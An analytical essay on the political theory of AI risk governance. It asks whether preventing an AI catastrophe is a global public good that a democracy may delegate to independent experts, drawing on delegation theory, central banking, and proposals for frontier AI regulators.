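# Is Preventing an AI Catastrophe a Public Good Beyond Distributive Politics?

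## The argument and its premises

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems will cause harm ranging from mass casualties to human extinction. The harm might come from people who misuse a system, for example to build a biological weapon, or from a system that its developers can no longer control. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. During 2026, politicians, company heads and researchers proposed rival plans for who should write the safety rules for these models, and several would give much of the job to independent experts.

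There is a simple case for doing so. Nobody wants the catastrophe. If everyone gains from preventing it, then preventing it looks a lot like keeping bridges standing: difficult, technical, and no place for party politics, because there are no losers whose interests a politician might defend. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so preventing it benefits everyone.
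2. That benefit is non-rival (one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can shut anyone else out of it).
3. Supplying such a good is a matter of efficiency, not of dividing gains and losses between people.
4. A democracy may leave matters of efficiency to independent experts.

Conclusion: a democracy may leave the control of frontier AI risk to independent experts.

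The argument in this form is a reconstruction that combines two claims with separate defenders: that AI safety is a global public good, and that elected politicians do well to hand some decisions to experts. Both claims are respectable, but whether together they imply the conclusion depends largely on how their terms are defined.

### The terms

A small riverside town that floods now and then will do for examples.

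A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. A town's flood siren is a public good because people can hear it without using it up, and the town cannot silence it for a household that refused to help pay for it. Economists call a public good global when its benefits reach people in all or nearly all countries.

A distributive choice makes some people better off and others worse off, or determines who pays. The town faces one when it decides whether the riverside households or all taxpayers should pay for the siren.

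A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. For example, moving the siren to the church tower is a Pareto improvement if the sound would carry further from there, the move costs nothing, and the church does not mind.

Here, an AI precaution is any measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe but imposes some burden. The town's equivalent is to close the riverside market whenever the water rises above a painted mark on the quay, so that fewer people drown but the stallholders lose a day's trade.

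Delegation means giving a public decision to an unelected body that elected politicians cannot easily overrule. The town delegates if it lets a river authority choose where to paint the mark and keeps no power to reopen the market. National governments delegate when they leave interest rates to a central bank. The usual reason for delegating is the body's expertise. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes agencies as expert bodies that know more about their field than the legislatures that created them, and says that courts review their actions.

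### From the catastrophe to the precaution

Everyone in the town can agree that drowning is bad and that the siren is worth having, and still disagree about the painted mark. The numbered argument has the same gap. It moves from Premise 1, which is about the catastrophe, to a conclusion about the precautions that experts would impose to prevent it, and those precautions have costs that fall on particular people.

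A little arithmetic makes the gap easier to see. Let a precaution lower the chance of catastrophe by Δp. For each person i, let Lᵢ be the loss that person would suffer in the catastrophe, and cᵢ what the precaution costs them, in money or in benefits that arrive later. On average, person i comes out ahead when

Δp × Lᵢ > cᵢ

Premise 1 guarantees only that Lᵢ is above zero for everybody. A Pareto improvement also requires Δp × Lᵢ to be at least as large as cᵢ for every person, and larger for at least one. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and two people each put their loss from a catastrophe at $10 million. Each gains $10,000 on average from the lower risk. If the precaution costs one of them $2,000 and the other $15,000, the first is $8,000 better off on average and the second is $5,000 worse off.

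A defender of premise 3 can use a looser sense of efficiency, in which a change is efficient when total gains exceed total costs. The example passes that test, with $20,000 of gains against $17,000 of costs. But the second person still loses money unless somebody compensates her, and whether to compensate her is a distributive choice. Premise 3 is plausible if efficiency is meant strictly, but costly precautions will then seldom qualify across a whole population. Many precautions qualify in the looser sense, though some of them leave some people worse off.

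Premise 1 also depends on the size of the catastrophe. It is close to trivially true of extinction, which would harm everyone alive. Legislators, though, often use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill in the US Congress, defined catastrophic risk in its July text (since revised) as a material risk that a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An event of that size would be terrible, but it would leave nearly everyone in the world physically unharmed. The argument is strongest when "catastrophe" means extinction or something near it, such as a permanent loss of human control.

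### Who defends which part

The best-known statement of the public-good claim came out of a meeting in Venice on 6–8 September 2024, the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring Chinese and Western scientists together. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, according to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), Bengio and his co-signatories argued that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the global nature of the risk makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

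They then proposed that national safety authorities agree on emergency preparedness: model registers, incident reports, contingency plans, and tripwires (warning signs fixed in advance). Before deploying models above certain capability levels, developers would have to make a safety case, an analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that a system is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research into verification, so that states could check developers' claims and perhaps one another's.

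The scheme gives experts actual power at one point. The signatories wrote that, for models above the early-warning thresholds, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. This would give the experts a veto over both products and research, but states would decide whether to grant it. The signatories defended safety cases by pointing to common practice in other safety-critical engineering. They used the public-good claim to call for cooperation between governments, not to justify the veto.

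Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, came closer to joining the two halves. Gardels edits the magazine Noema and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. He compared the meeting with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped bring about nuclear arms treaties, and concluded that only "disinterested scientists" who know AI from the inside could correct the haste of those who profit from it. But he was appealing to scientists' moral authority, and Pugwash never had legal power over any country's missiles. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also comes close. It appeals to the common good of humanity and recommends that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI take a guiding and coordinating role, which again falls short of making binding rules.

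More often, writers use the public-good label to draw conclusions about funding. If people benefit from a good whether or not they pay, each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, argued for this reason that individual nations will underinvest in reducing the risk of disaster. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) states premise 2 almost word for word and raises the concern that AI developers will free-ride on one another's safety data. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the risk of underfunding as a reason for an international safety research project, which would employ many experts but give them no authority over anyone else. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask how well the label fits AI safety.

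Defenders of expert rule-making start from different premises. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. He argues that AI is too complex and changes too fast for ordinary bureaucracy, and that an independent nonprofit board can resist political pressure better than government agencies, whose heads the president can now dismiss at will. His argument does not rely on AI safety being a public good. An April 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, adds that courts cannot undo a catastrophe or compensate for it afterwards, so a regulator has to act beforehand and must be able to update its rules without waiting for Congress.

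Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a similar body. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that its board would have an independent majority and include Turing Award winners. Semafor reported in *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if tests turned up major risks. A board with that power would help decide how long everybody else waits for better AI. Thomas doubts that eminent scientists are the right people for the board. He thinks members need judgement and political savvy, which suggests that the work is not purely technical.

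Premise 4 has a precedent in the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's theory that democracies may delegate questions of efficiency but should leave redistribution to elected politicians. In practice the experts must also be independent, which is hard to ensure. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Lobbyists are another source of pressure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that powerful interest groups would press a central regulator for rules that suit them. A licensed profession, for instance, might demand that one of its members review any AI output that competes with its work. If so, an expert regulator would end up making distributive choices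 even if nobody had intended it to.

Premise 1 does not favour experts by itself either. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* starts from much the same idea and concludes that science should inform policymakers and citizens everywhere. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* assigns decisions about frontier risk to representative government.

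### The precautions on the table

The precautions in use or under discussion in late 2026 range from publishing safety documents to halting development. California, New York and Illinois already require developers to publish a safety framework, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills in Congress that would go further. Together, the bills include licences for releasing advanced models, government evaluators inside the companies, liability for harm to third parties, emergency orders to halt a model, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Washington has also applied export controls to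 advanced chips and, briefly, to a finished model, Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company had to disable until negotiations ended the restriction, as Thomas recounts. Thomas would also use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training to decide which developers the rules bind. Some people also want the ability to slow development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to deliberately pace automated AI development.

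Publishing a document costs a large company very little, while a ceiling on the growth of capabilities delays whatever benefits better models would bring to everyone waiting for them. An expert body that could choose any measure in this range would therefore also be deciding how large a burden to impose and who bears it.

### Where the critics attack

One reply is that people who would all suffer in a catastrophe may still differ in risk tolerance, the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept for a given benefit. Any single level of safety will then be too strict for some and too lax for others. This challenges premise 3, because efficiency in the strict sense does not determine which level to choose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two groups in this position, each willing to expose the public to certain risks for its own goals,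 and recommends ways for both to share in governing the technology.

Critics also argue that someone with a fatal illness that more advanced AI might cure could lose more from a delay than she gains from the lower risk. This is an objection to the inference marked by "so" in premise 1, because a catastrophe can be bad for everyone even if a particular way of preventing it is bad for some people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the timing of advanced AI with this trade-off in mind.

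Even when a precaution makes everyone safer, somebody has to decide how to divide the cost. This also counts against premise 3, and it applies even where people agree completely about how much safety they want. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives an example from the current proposals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply.

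## When a democracy may hand decisions to unelected experts

According to Premise 4, a democracy may leave matters of efficiency to independent experts. Nearly everyone accepts this in some form. Judges settle property disputes, food safety agencies apply technical standards, and hardly anybody wants a vote on either. But elected politicians write tax law in great detail and show no sign of handing it over, though it is at least as technical as food safety. Defending Premise 4 requires a principle that explains the difference, and the best-known one comes from a debate about the European Union.

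### Majone's dividing line

By the 1990s many scholars complained of a "democratic deficit" in the EU. Ministers and officials in Brussels made rules that national parliaments could not control and that no European election could overturn. Majone replied that, for most of what the EU did, this was as it should be. Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, set out his reasoning before attacking it. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

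1. Markets sometimes fail. A factory pollutes a river and pays nothing for the damage, or a manufacturer knows about a defect that buyers cannot see.
2. Regulation corrects such failures. The failure was wasting something, so correcting it can be a Pareto improvement.
3. Redistribution cannot do this, because whatever one group receives another group gives up.
4. An elected majority in charge of regulation would bend it towards what the majority wants in the short term, at the minority's expense and even against its own long-term interests. A gain for everyone would become a fight over shares.
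5. Regulation should therefore go to bodies that no majority controls, while redistribution stays with elected politicians.

Majone calls unelected bodies such as central banks, competition authorities and courts non-majoritarian institutions. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) argued that doubts about their legitimacy should be met by making them more accountable, not less independent. In practice this means open decision-making, review by courts and ombudsmen, and scrutiny by parliaments and the press.

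If Majone is right, premise 4 is true, and the argument about AI depends on premise 3, the claim that AI precautions are matters of efficiency in his strict sense.

### Regulation has losers too

Follesdal and Hix concede that a democracy may keep purely Pareto-improving policies away from majority control, but only if the policy reliably has no losers and there is a single right answer. The second condition matters even when everyone benefits. Suppose two safety standards would each leave everyone better off than no standard at all, but one suits large firms and the other suits small ones. Choosing between them would still decide who gains more.

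Few real policies meet both conditions. Follesdal and Hix arrange policies along a line from mostly efficient to mostly redistributive. Court rulings on property and technical standards for consumer products lie at the efficient end, since there are few correct outcomes and the standard has largely settled who gets what. Interest rates and competition policy come next, followed by most of the EU's work, which is building and regulating a single market. Opening a market to foreign competition makes it work better but hurts domestic producers who had it to themselves. An emissions standard cleans the air at the factory's expense. Spending programmes, such as farm subsidies, lie at the redistributive end.

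AI precautions would fall at different points along the same line. A rule requiring developers to report accidents belongs near the product standards. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow belongs much further along, because it would delay benefits that some people need far more urgently than others.

Follesdal and Hix have another objection, which would hold even if regulators always chose well. People form their opinions about emissions standards partly by listening to rival parties argue, so an expert body that gave people what they want today might be giving them something they would reject after a proper debate. Public silence doesn't prove that nobody cares, since voters are unlikely to react to an issue on which no party offers an alternative. A good record is not enough either, because people who cannot remove a benevolent ruler have no assurance about his successor.

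They also point out that, without a recognised opposition, people find it hard to oppose a policy without opposing the whole system. They think this helps explain why so much discontent with EU policy turned into discontent with the EU. Likewise, people who find a frontier AI regulator's limits too strict, and can find no party that offers looser ones, may decide that the regulator should be abolished.

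Majone's best answer holds even if regulation has losers. In his 1998 paper, he points out that expertise alone cannot explain why governments delegate, because they can hire experts and keep the decision for themselves. They find it much harder to keep a promise. A politician who may be out of office in three years has little reason to back a policy whose benefits take ten years to arrive, and no parliament can stop the next one from reversing it. Economists call this a problem of credible commitment.

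Majone's clearest example is public utilities. A water company spends heavily on pipes that it cannot move or use for anything else. Once the pipes are in the ground, a government can win votes by forcing prices below what it cost to lay them. Companies that see this coming do not lay the pipes. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922. According to historical research Majone cites, they did so to stop cities from imposing rules so onerous that nobody would invest again.

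An independent water regulator leaves some people worse off. Customers who would have had cheap water this year must pay full price, and some older customers will not live to benefit from the new pipes. The case for independence is that the town as a whole does better if its government can limit its own future choices.

This only partly answers Follesdal and Hix. They write that Majone offers no reason for shielding distributive choices from democratic contest, and credible commitment is such a reason. But it only explains why a society might want to bind itself to a decision, and nothing in the water example suggests that the regulator should make that decision. The argument also applies far too widely, because short-sighted politicians are a problem in almost every area of government, including taxation.

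### Tucker's criteria

Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, tried to identify which commitment problems justify an independent agency. He calls an agency independent if it controls its own instruments, politicians cannot easily dismiss its members, and it does not depend on politicians for an annual budget. America's Securities and Exchange Commission does not meet this definition because Congress votes on its budget every year.

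Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, agrees with Majone that expertise alone is not enough to justify delegating a decision. An expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a politician. A minister who ignored published advice about a dangerous model would at least have to do so publicly. This is a problem for anyone who wants to delegate AI safety mainly because experts understand the technology better. Tucker therefore requires a task to pass three further tests.

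The public must have broadly settled preferences about the agency's purpose. Tucker contrasts financial stability with environmental policy, because people may agree that banks should not collapse but still disagree about how much growth to give up for cleaner air. Frontier AI risk meets this condition if the purpose is simply to avoid extinction, but it may well fail if the purpose includes a particular trade-off between risk and benefit. Only surveys can show how far people agree on that trade-off.

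There must also be a credible commitment problem. Frontier AI risk clearly meets this condition, because the benefits of releasing a powerful model come immediately, while the catastrophe might never happen or might happen under a different government.

Finally, the agency must not have to make big choices about distribution or a society's basic values. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of policies that fail this test. Whether a frontier AI agency passes depends on its powers. An agency that checks safety documents would probably pass, but one that can halt development for everybody would not.

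Tucker's book has a longer list of seven criteria, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints and applies to American financial agencies. The additional criteria are mostly practical. Legislators must be able to specify the goal, and "prevent catastrophe" is a poor specification because it leaves open how much prevention is enough. There must be good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and there must be experts outside the agency who can judge them. AI has the outside experts, but licences and pauses for frontier models have little track record. The legislature must be able to oversee the agency, which would be difficult if the most important evidence were too dangerous to publish. Finally, society must esteem the agency's members enough that they would be ashamed to abandon its goal. A board of Turing Award winners, such as Hassabis has in mind,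 might meet that criterion.

Preventing financial crises is probably the task most similar to preventing an AI catastrophe that governments have already delegated. In both cases officials impose costs every year to avoid a rare disaster. Money and Banking finds that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, meets Tucker's criteria less well at preventing crises than at controlling inflation. The law does not specify how resilient the financial system should be. Much of the information belongs to individual banks, so the public cannot see it. Officials also have to negotiate privately with foreign regulators. Tucker is harsher about bank supervision in general, which he calls a "trust us" regime. Supervisors cannot publish a bank's condition, so legislators can hold them to account only after the bank has failed.

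His remedy is for elected politicians to decide, or at least approve, how much resilience they want. They could, for example, set a limit on the expected frequency of crises on the scale of 2008. A legislature could likewise set the highest yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that it would accept. Over a long enough period, legislators can count financial crises to see whether they come more often than planned, but they could not compile such a record for human extinction. They would have to rely on estimates, many of them from the agency whose work they were trying to judge.

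Tucker presents his principles as both necessary and sufficient for an agency's legitimacy. Jens van 't Klooster, in a review of *Unelected Power*, finds this implausibly strict. The principles contain between 17 and more than 40 separate conditions, depending on how one counts, and he doubts that missing a single one would make an agency illegitimate. He thinks they work better as sufficient conditions, so that an agency that meets them all has an answer to the standard democratic objections. That seems right. An AI regulator with the power to impose a pause would not be illegitimate merely because it failed the distribution test, but its defenders would need another argument for its legitimacy.

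### What politicians and bureaucrats want

Tucker's confidence in independent officials draws partly on the work of the economists Alesina and Tabellini (2004). In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, they use a mathematical model to find out which tasks suit elected politicians and which suit unelected officials, whom they call bureaucrats. In the model, the politician wants to win the next election, while the bureaucrat wants a good career and so wants people to think he is able. They do not assume that either is public-spirited.

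In the simplest version the result of a policy, y, is the sum of the policymaker's ability, θ, and his effort, a:

y = θ + a

Everyone can see y, but nobody outside can tell how much of it came from ability and how much from effort. Effort is unpleasant, and each extra unit is more unpleasant than the one before. Let C′(a) stand for the cost of one more unit. Each policymaker keeps working until that cost equals the reward:

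bureaucrat: 1 = C′(a)

politician: 1 / (σ√(2π)) = C′(a)

Here σ measures how widely ability varies among the people who might hold the post, and winning office is worth 1. The bureaucrat gains a full unit of reputation for each extra unit of performance. The politician gains from extra effort only if it tips the election, which a little more effort seldom does when ability varies widely. So as σ rises, the politician works less hard, while the bureaucrat's effort stays the same. This is one reason bureaucrats suit technical work, where talent accounts for much of the difference between good and bad results.

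Alesina and Tabellini add that bureaucrats do well if legislators can describe good performance in advance and the description will stay valid, or if politicians face a strong temptation to grab short-term benefits. Politicians do better when the public may change its mind about what it wants. Their example is foreign policy, where American preferences shifted sharply after 11 September 2001 in a way that no one writing a mission statement the year before would have anticipated.

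The speed of change in AI is therefore a reason both for and against handing decisions to experts. Thomas counts it in favour of an independent body. In the model, a complex and changing environment favours politicians, because nobody can write the bureaucrat a mission that covers every situation that might arise. These claims are compatible, since an expert may be the best person to revise a testing method every month but poorly placed to notice that the public no longer wants what the tests were meant to achieve.

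Independent officials have their clearest advantage over politicians in resisting lobbying. A company can legally help a politician by contributing to his campaign, but paying a bureaucrat for influence is illegal. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that, where courts work well, bureaucrats are the safer choice for tasks in which a few powerful interests have large stakes. Regulating frontier AI is such a task. Follesdal and Hix expect the opposite, because the firms that an agency regulates lobby it hardest. Alesina and Tabellini acknowledge in a footnote that the prospect of a well-paid job after leaving office can influence an official as a bribe would. An AI regulator would be especially exposed to this, since only a handful of companies have trained the staff it would need.

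### Who pays the losers

The part of the model most relevant to AI precautions is about compensation. Alesina and Tabellini imagine two groups of voters, each of which benefits from a different public task. One task also harms the group it doesn't benefit, but nobody knows in advance which task. The policymaker can move money between the groups.

The politician needs both groups' votes, so he moves money between them until he is equally likely to lose either one. In the model, this leaves the groups equally well off. The bureaucrat has a mission that legislators wrote before anyone knew who would be hurt. The natural mission is to make the two groups' total as large as possible. Moving money from one group to the other does not change that total, so he never does it.

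Suppose a new road would be worth 10 to a town's commuters and cost the people who live beside it 4. The bureaucrat builds the road because the total gain is 6, but he doesn't compensate the residents. The politician also builds it, then transfers 7 from the commuters to the residents, leaving each group 3 better off. This assumes that transferring money costs nothing; otherwise, compensation would be incomplete. However, the politician puts less effort into each task because he can lose the election over either one. The published version of this work, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), kept compensation as a reason to prefer politicians.

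The same thing would happen with the AI precaution that left one person $8,000 better off and another $5,000 worse off. An agency ordered to reduce catastrophic risk would impose it, and so would an agency ordered to weigh total benefits against total costs. Neither would get credit for compensating the second person, and neither would probably have the money or legal authority to do so. Unless the legislature compensates her separately, handing the precaution to an agency amounts to deciding that she bears the loss.

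In another version of the model, even a purely distributive decision may be better left to a bureaucrat. A policymaker divides a cake among three voters. A politician needs only two votes to win, so he gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. He can also put in less effort, because half of a smaller cake will still keep his two supporters happy. A bureaucrat told to divide the cake equally gives each voter a third and works as hard as ever.

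Now let the voters choose between them behind a veil of ignorance, which means without knowing which of the three they will turn out to be. Take a cake of 30 slices, and suppose that a person's satisfaction equals the square root of the number of slices they get, so that each extra slice matters less than the last. Even if the politician bakes as large a cake as the bureaucrat, the averages come out like this:

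| Who divides the cake | Shares | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucrat with instructions to be fair | 10, 10, 10 | 3.16 |
| Politician | 15, 15, 0 | 2.58 |
| Bureaucrat who gives everything to a favourite | 30, 0, 0 | 1.83 |

The figures are only an illustration, but the ranking follows Alesina and Tabellini's reasoning. A cautious voter would choose the fair bureaucrat over the politician, and might well choose the politician over a bureaucrat who can divide the cake as he likes. In their 2004 paper, they thought the second kind of bureaucrat was more realistic, because it is hard to write precise instructions for redistribution in a complex world. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), they left the matter open, arguing that the best choice depends on how the bureaucrat can be instructed.

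So distributive choices are not always safest with elected politicians. A minority that expects to lose every vote may prefer an official with fair instructions. But "fair" is much harder to define for AI precautions than for dividing a cake. It could mean that everyone faces the same risk, that everyone bears the same burden, or that people who are already ill come first. These rules would lead to different policies, so someone has to choose one before anyone can instruct the official.

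We also cannot assume that politicians delegate the right tasks. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, conclude that politicians will delegate some tasks, but in general not those that society would benefit most from delegating. In their model, politicians keep redistributive tasks because these help them build winning coalitions, and they may gladly give up risky tasks because they can then blame an independent agency for failures. A legislature eager to delegate frontier AI risk might be recognising the limits of its expertise, or it might be trying to avoid blame.

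### Central banks

Defenders of premise 4 are likely to cite central banks, which are independent in most rich democracies, employ experts, and control something that affects everybody. According to van 't Klooster, economists before the financial crisis of 2007–8 tended to see monetary policy as a technical task with little effect on distribution. The central bank had one simple tool, the interest rate, and one clear goal, stable prices. Alesina and Tabellini took a similar view in 2004, although they noted that monetary policy affects debtors and creditors differently.

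The crisis made this view hard to defend. Central banks turned to quantitative easing, creating money to buy large amounts of government bonds and other assets. This raises asset prices, and rich people own most assets. Van 't Klooster cites Bank of England estimates that its programme raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by around £3,000 each, while the wealthiest households gained £350,000 on average. Ordinary monetary policy has losers too, because slowing the economy to fight inflation keeps some people out of work who would otherwise have had jobs.

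The rule against delegating distributive choices, read at its strictest, implies that central banks should not be independent. Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, accepts this implication and treats it as a reason to look for something better than the rule. Ending independence would sacrifice the credibility that makes monetary policy work, which he considers as undesirable as leaving the policy's distributive consequences unchecked. He therefore proposes three institutional arrangements for managing the tension.

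In a later paper, *Legitimacy Challenges to Central Banks*, Dietsch (2020) uses the distinction between input and output legitimacy to examine the unintended effects of monetary policy on inequality and the environment. Roughly, an institution has input legitimacy if the right people have a say in its decisions, and output legitimacy if the decisions turn out well. Independent agencies have little input legitimacy and try to make up for it with output legitimacy. But low inflation is only one of a central bank's outputs. If its policies also increase inequality, and voters never approved that, then keeping inflation low does not settle whether the arrangement is legitimate.

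Not everyone will want to keep central banks independent. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that central bank independence should at least be reconsidered, partly because monetary policy had moved closer to matters that elected institutions normally decide. Someone who agrees with Summers can keep the strict rule and give up the independent central bank, but anyone who wants to keep the bank independent has to accept a less strict rule.

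A ban on unelected experts making any decision with distributive effects would be unworkable, since even a food safety standard costs some producers more than others. A ban on decisions with distributive aims would be too weak, because an agency that delayed advanced AI by ten years could truthfully say that it had not meant to make anyone worse off. Tucker's own version lies in between. As van 't Klooster interprets it, an agency's decisions may have distributive effects, but its mandate must specify what officials should do when they face a big trade-off.

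Van 't Klooster doubts that central banks can meet even this condition. The effects of monetary policy are hard to predict, and no mandate specifies exactly how much unemployment to accept for how much price stability. Politicians could rewrite the mandate whenever a new trade-off came up, but then they would be running monetary policy themselves, and nobody would believe their promises about inflation. As a partial solution, Money and Banking suggests writing down limits in advance and making them tighter for tools with larger distributive effects. For AI, this would let an agency revise its tests freely but require a vote before it could impose a long pause.

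If central bank independence is defensible, premise 4 needs rewriting. A democracy may delegate a decision even if it is not purely a matter of efficiency. Efficiency alone also does not justify delegation, since a minister with good advisers can pursue it too. The better argument for an independent AI agency is that elected politicians cannot be trusted to keep their own promises about safety. This argument works only if those politicians have first decided what to promise.

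Even then, an elected government can correct how a central bank's decisions distribute gains and losses, but it might be unable to do the same for an AI agency's. Tucker holds that elected governments bear the final responsibility for the distributive effects of monetary policy. A parliament that thinks quantitative easing has made the rich too rich can tax them. It could also repay a startup for the cost of a safety audit. But it could do nothing for a patient who died waiting for a treatment that a delayed AI model would have discovered, nor could it compensate anyone after an extinction that a stricter agency would have prevented. The largest losses from regulating too strictly or too loosely are irreversible, so an elected government could not leave the trade-off to the agency and correct the results later.

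## Whether preventing an AI catastrophe is a public good

Premises 1 and 2 look like the safest part of the argument. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, and nobody could use up the benefit of avoiding it or keep that benefit from anyone else. This seems obviously true when the benefit is human survival, but much less true when it is the protection provided by a vaccine stockpile or a hospital's cyber defences, which a government might fund to prevent an AI catastrophe or limit the damage.

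### The outcome and the means

Everyone in the riverside town wants to prevent drownings, and the means include the siren, a shed full of sandbags, and an engineer who understands the river. The siren is a public good, but the sandbags are not, because a bag at one door cannot also protect the next, and the town can lock the shed. The engineer's time is limited in the same way. Her knowledge could help every town downstream, but only if she publishes it.

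Blomquist and colleagues, who work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and other institutes, use the two tests to sort international goods into four types. An oil reserve is a private good because it is rival and excludable. Fish in the open ocean are a common good because they are rival, but it is hard to keep other fleets away. A satellite network is a club good because one more user doesn't reduce what the others get, but the operator can refuse to connect someone. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are public goods.

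Human survival belongs with the stable climate. One person's survival doesn't leave less of it for others, and no company could sell it to subscribers only. The means of achieving it are more varied:

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can somebody shut others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | No | No |
| A published method for testing models | No | No |
| Unpublished safety research | No | Yes |
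| Warnings from a body that monitors developers | No | Yes, until it publishes them |
| Researchers' time and computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Security equipment installed in one hospital | Yes | Yes |

Blomquist and colleagues draw much the same distinction between a core good and the tools that help provide it. They also describe three layers of public goods in AI. The technical layer consists of safe and reliable systems and shared tools for testing them. Unlike clean air, these exist only if people build and maintain them. The knowledge layer is scientific understanding, which becomes more valuable as more people contribute, although a few institutions hold most of the expertise. They leave open whether this knowledge is itself a public good or just a tool for providing safety. The institutional layer includes rules and procedures for responding to accidents. Any country can copy these,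 but it may not have the trained staff to carry them out.

International statements about AI as a public good have focused on different parts of this structure. In Blomquist and colleagues' reading, the public good is safety protocols and verification methods in the IDAIS statement from Venice, and scientific knowledge in the Manhattan Declaration, which Bengio and other experts put forward later the same month. Two people can therefore agree that AI safety is a global public good but mean different things by it.

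The difference matters because, under the argument's conclusion, experts would control the means of preventing a catastrophe. An agency with enough staff to examine only five models a year has to choose which five, and one that discovers a dangerous flaw has to choose whom to tell. The fact that human survival is a public good doesn't settle either choice.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

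Even non-rival knowledge can be hard to share if it has a second use. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Better interpretability helps people notice when a model is going wrong, but it may also help engineers build more powerful and riskier systems.

They think some safety work is easy to separate from such advances, including shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident reporting procedures. Other work, such as making models more reliable or using AI to supervise other AI, is harder to separate. A government that fears a rival may keep this second kind secret, even if sharing it would make everybody safer. Companies also have an incentive to describe ordinary product improvements as safety research.

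Blomquist and colleagues argue that the paradox may stop particular safety measures from being public goods without changing whether safety itself is one. That is correct by definition, but the world gets less safety if the countries best able to produce it will not share those measures.

Cybersecurity already works this way. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first restrict the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. This keeps the capabilities from attackers, but also from every defender OpenAI has not chosen. European institutions have also had to wait for access to an Anthropic model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

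Governments can also exclude people. An American order in June 2026 cut off users in Europe and elsewhere from two of Anthropic's most powerful models. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that the European Commission responded that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. The Commission objected to who could use the models in the meantime and did not dispute that the risks were shared.

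### Catastrophes that spare some people

Premise 1 requires Lᵢ, person i's loss in a catastrophe, to be above zero for everyone. Extinction meets that requirement. As catastrophes get smaller, losses become more uneven, and some people may lose nothing.

A pandemic started with an AI-designed virus would endanger people everywhere, but it would be far more dangerous for an elderly person in a crowded city without a working hospital than for a healthy person who could stay home until a vaccine arrived. Blomquist and colleagues treat pandemic prevention as a global public good because infections cross borders. Vaccine doses are different, because each one protects one patient and a government can keep its doses for its own citizens. A few people would even profit from the pandemic, such as the owners of a company that made the vaccine.

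A cyberattack on infrastructure can affect people even more unevenly. If it shuts down one country's electricity grid, patients on ventilators may die while people on another continent notice nothing. Suppose a precaution makes such an attack one percentage point less likely. Someone who would lose the equivalent of $1 million gains $10,000 on average, and someone far away who would lose $100 gains $1. Both benefit and neither can be excluded, so the lower risk still counts as a public good. But if each has to pay $50 towards the precaution, only the first has a reason to agree.

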